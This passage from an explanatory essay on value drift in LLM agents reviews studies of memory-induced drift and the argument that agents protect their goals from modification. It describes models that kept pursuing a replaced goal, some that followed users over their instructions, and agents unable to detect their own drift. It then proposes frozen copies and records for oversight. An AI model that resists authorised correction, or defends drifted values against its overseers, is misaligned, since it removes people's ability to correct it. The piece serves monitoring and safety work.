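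### Changes that outlast their cause

Restoring an agent's instructions may not restore its behaviour. Tallam gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then changed the description to favour quick, decisive answers. While the new description was in place, the agent built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

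A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the quick, decisive style. The score was 2.0 before the change, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the reversal. The share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one model on five tasks, with another model as the judge. The agent may also have inferred from its notes what the users wanted and done that, without its values changing.

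Tallam followed it with a pilot on two models and ten tasks that measured, without a judge, how far each answer moved from the original. About 80% of the shift in meaning remained after the reversal. But the memories in this pilot were 50 ordinary technical questions and answers with no bearing on caution or speed, and adding almost any text to a model's context can change what it writes. The pilot had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memories, so its results can't distinguish a lasting change from this general effect.

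In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that stored notes can redirect an agent. They gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, then an unrelated professional task. In one case, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose between a quick and a thorough check before merging a large product catalogue. With such memories, the models chose worse values for 38% to 83% of the critical settings than they did with no memories, compared with only 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

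Those rates are much higher than a company should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios with no such overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

A note that the manager hates waiting in restaurants could lead the repair agent to shorten its checks on a database. Tracing the note's origin wouldn't expose the problem, because the note may come from a reliable source and nobody need have planted it. Some memory systems increase the risk by dropping the restaurant and storing only that the manager hates waiting. The engineer can test for the effect by running the same practice repairs with the agent's notes about people and with neutral notes of the same length.

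Before blaming drift, she should also check that the agent had the intended values to begin with. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave values based on a worldwide survey to about 1,200 simulated people and had them discuss topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. After each discussion, the agents updated a memory of how it had affected their values. More than half never expressed their assigned values properly, while only 2% to 7% drifted later. The models were playing roles, so the rates may not apply to a working agent. But if the repair agent skips backups in April and nobody tested it in March, the company can't tell whether the agent's values changed or were never the intended ones.

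### Would an agent protect its own values?

According to a well-known argument, a sufficiently capable agent would prevent this kind of drift by itself. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all goal-seeking systems will protect their goals from modification. Such a system judges possible futures by its present goals, so it will prefer to keep those goals if it expects that changing them would lead it to do less to achieve them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers, because it would then play less chess.

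An agent may not always have reason to preserve its goals. A defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones if the alternative were destruction. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of a machine that wants only to make paperclips but could have reason to change its goal when a more powerful AI orders it to. Omohundro also described the drive to preserve goals as a tendency that appears "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to prevent it.

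*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This is a good point about what rationality forbids, but it is less reassuring about what an agent will do, because an agent that plans ahead still has its old goal when it decides whether to allow the change.

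*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a different objection about self-preservation that also applies here. Something that helps an agent achieve one goal may not serve all its goals together. If the repair agent wants both to fix faults and to respect the company's decisions, accepting an authorised change could serve its goals better than resisting it.

Evidence from current models is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers point out that this doesn't show active resistance, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason not to infer resistance from ratings. Agents in the investment simulation often failed to protect goals they had received only as instructions. Goals that come from training could be more stable, but the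 simulation didn't test them.

Even if Omohundro is right, an agent that protects its values is safe only if the values are good and people can still correct them. If the repair agent valued closing tickets above keeping data, its drive to protect its values would make it defend that mistake. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. In one of their tests, they rewrote the agent's instructions partway through a run, changing its goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit, though they may have missed the change. A test that rewarded only stability would have given both models a top score, even though neither adopted the new goal.

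### When the judge has changed

The agent can't easily detect its own drift, because it judges the change by its current values. Suppose it has come to care mainly about closing tickets. If the engineer asks whether it still does its job properly, it may sincerely say yes and call the backups it used to make a waste of time. By Omohundro's argument, it also has reason to stop her from changing its values back.

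At the end of each run of the investment simulation, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, named one in a large majority of runs. The agents' answers matched their behaviour, which made the answers useful to researchers who knew the original goal. But an agent that checked its behaviour against its own current description of its goal would have found nothing wrong.

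The engineer therefore needs to compare the agent with something that hasn't changed along with it. A dated record of the agent's choices from March is easy to keep, and a program can make the comparison without asking the agent's opinion. The agent must not be able to edit the record. It shouldn't interpret the record either, because an agent with new values could read a rule such as "take reasonable care of data" to fit them. The main weakness of a record is that it covers only the questions someone thought to ask in March.

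An unchanged copy of the agent can answer new questions. If the company saved the model, instructions and notes in March, it can show the copy a fault from today and see whether the copy would make a backup. The copy needs the relevant facts that the agent has learned since March, or a difference in knowledge will look like a difference in values. If the model is hosted, the provider also has to keep the old version available.

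The engineer can find the source of a change by moving one part at a time from the present agent into the March copy. Here are invented results from 100 practice repairs with each combination:

| Weights | Instructions | Notes | Repairs with a backup first |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | 95 |
| Present | March | March | 94 |
| March | Present | March | 95 |
| March | March | Present | 71 |
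| March | March | March, plus neutral text to match the present length | 93 |

The current notes account for the drop, and the last row shows that extra text alone doesn't cause it. Restoring the instructions would not have reversed it. The engineer should find the entries responsible, remove them from the notes and run the practice repairs again.

A copy of the agent from March can't show whether the values it had in March were right. It would judge later changes by those values, so it might treat an improvement as a mistake. Checking the values themselves requires an outside examiner, who can find out what the company wants now and whether the old behaviour served it. The examiner could be a person or another model, but another model may have drifted too, or may share the agent's faults if both had similar training. The examiner should look at what the agent did before reading its explanation,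 which may be persuasive whether or not the change was good.

To tell an authorised revision from drift, the company has to record its decisions separately from the agent's behaviour. Each entry should give the date, the new rule, who approved it and which choices the rule should change. The agent's own approval doesn't count, and neither does a message from whoever is talking to it. Agents can confuse a user's message with an authorised instruction. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user.

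Suppose instead that, in the month before the retest, the company had decided that repairs on test servers no longer needed backups. The engineer adds the new rule to the March copy and gives it the 200 choices again. Of the 20 choices about test servers, 19 switch from caution to speed, and the present agent made the same 19 switches. That leaves 11 changes among the other 180 choices, or 6%, the same rate as on a single day. Five of them went towards speed and six towards caution. The company's decision accounts for all the changes above the single-day rate, so she has no evidence of drift. If the copy had switched and the present agent had not, the present agent's choices would have stayed the same when they should have changed.
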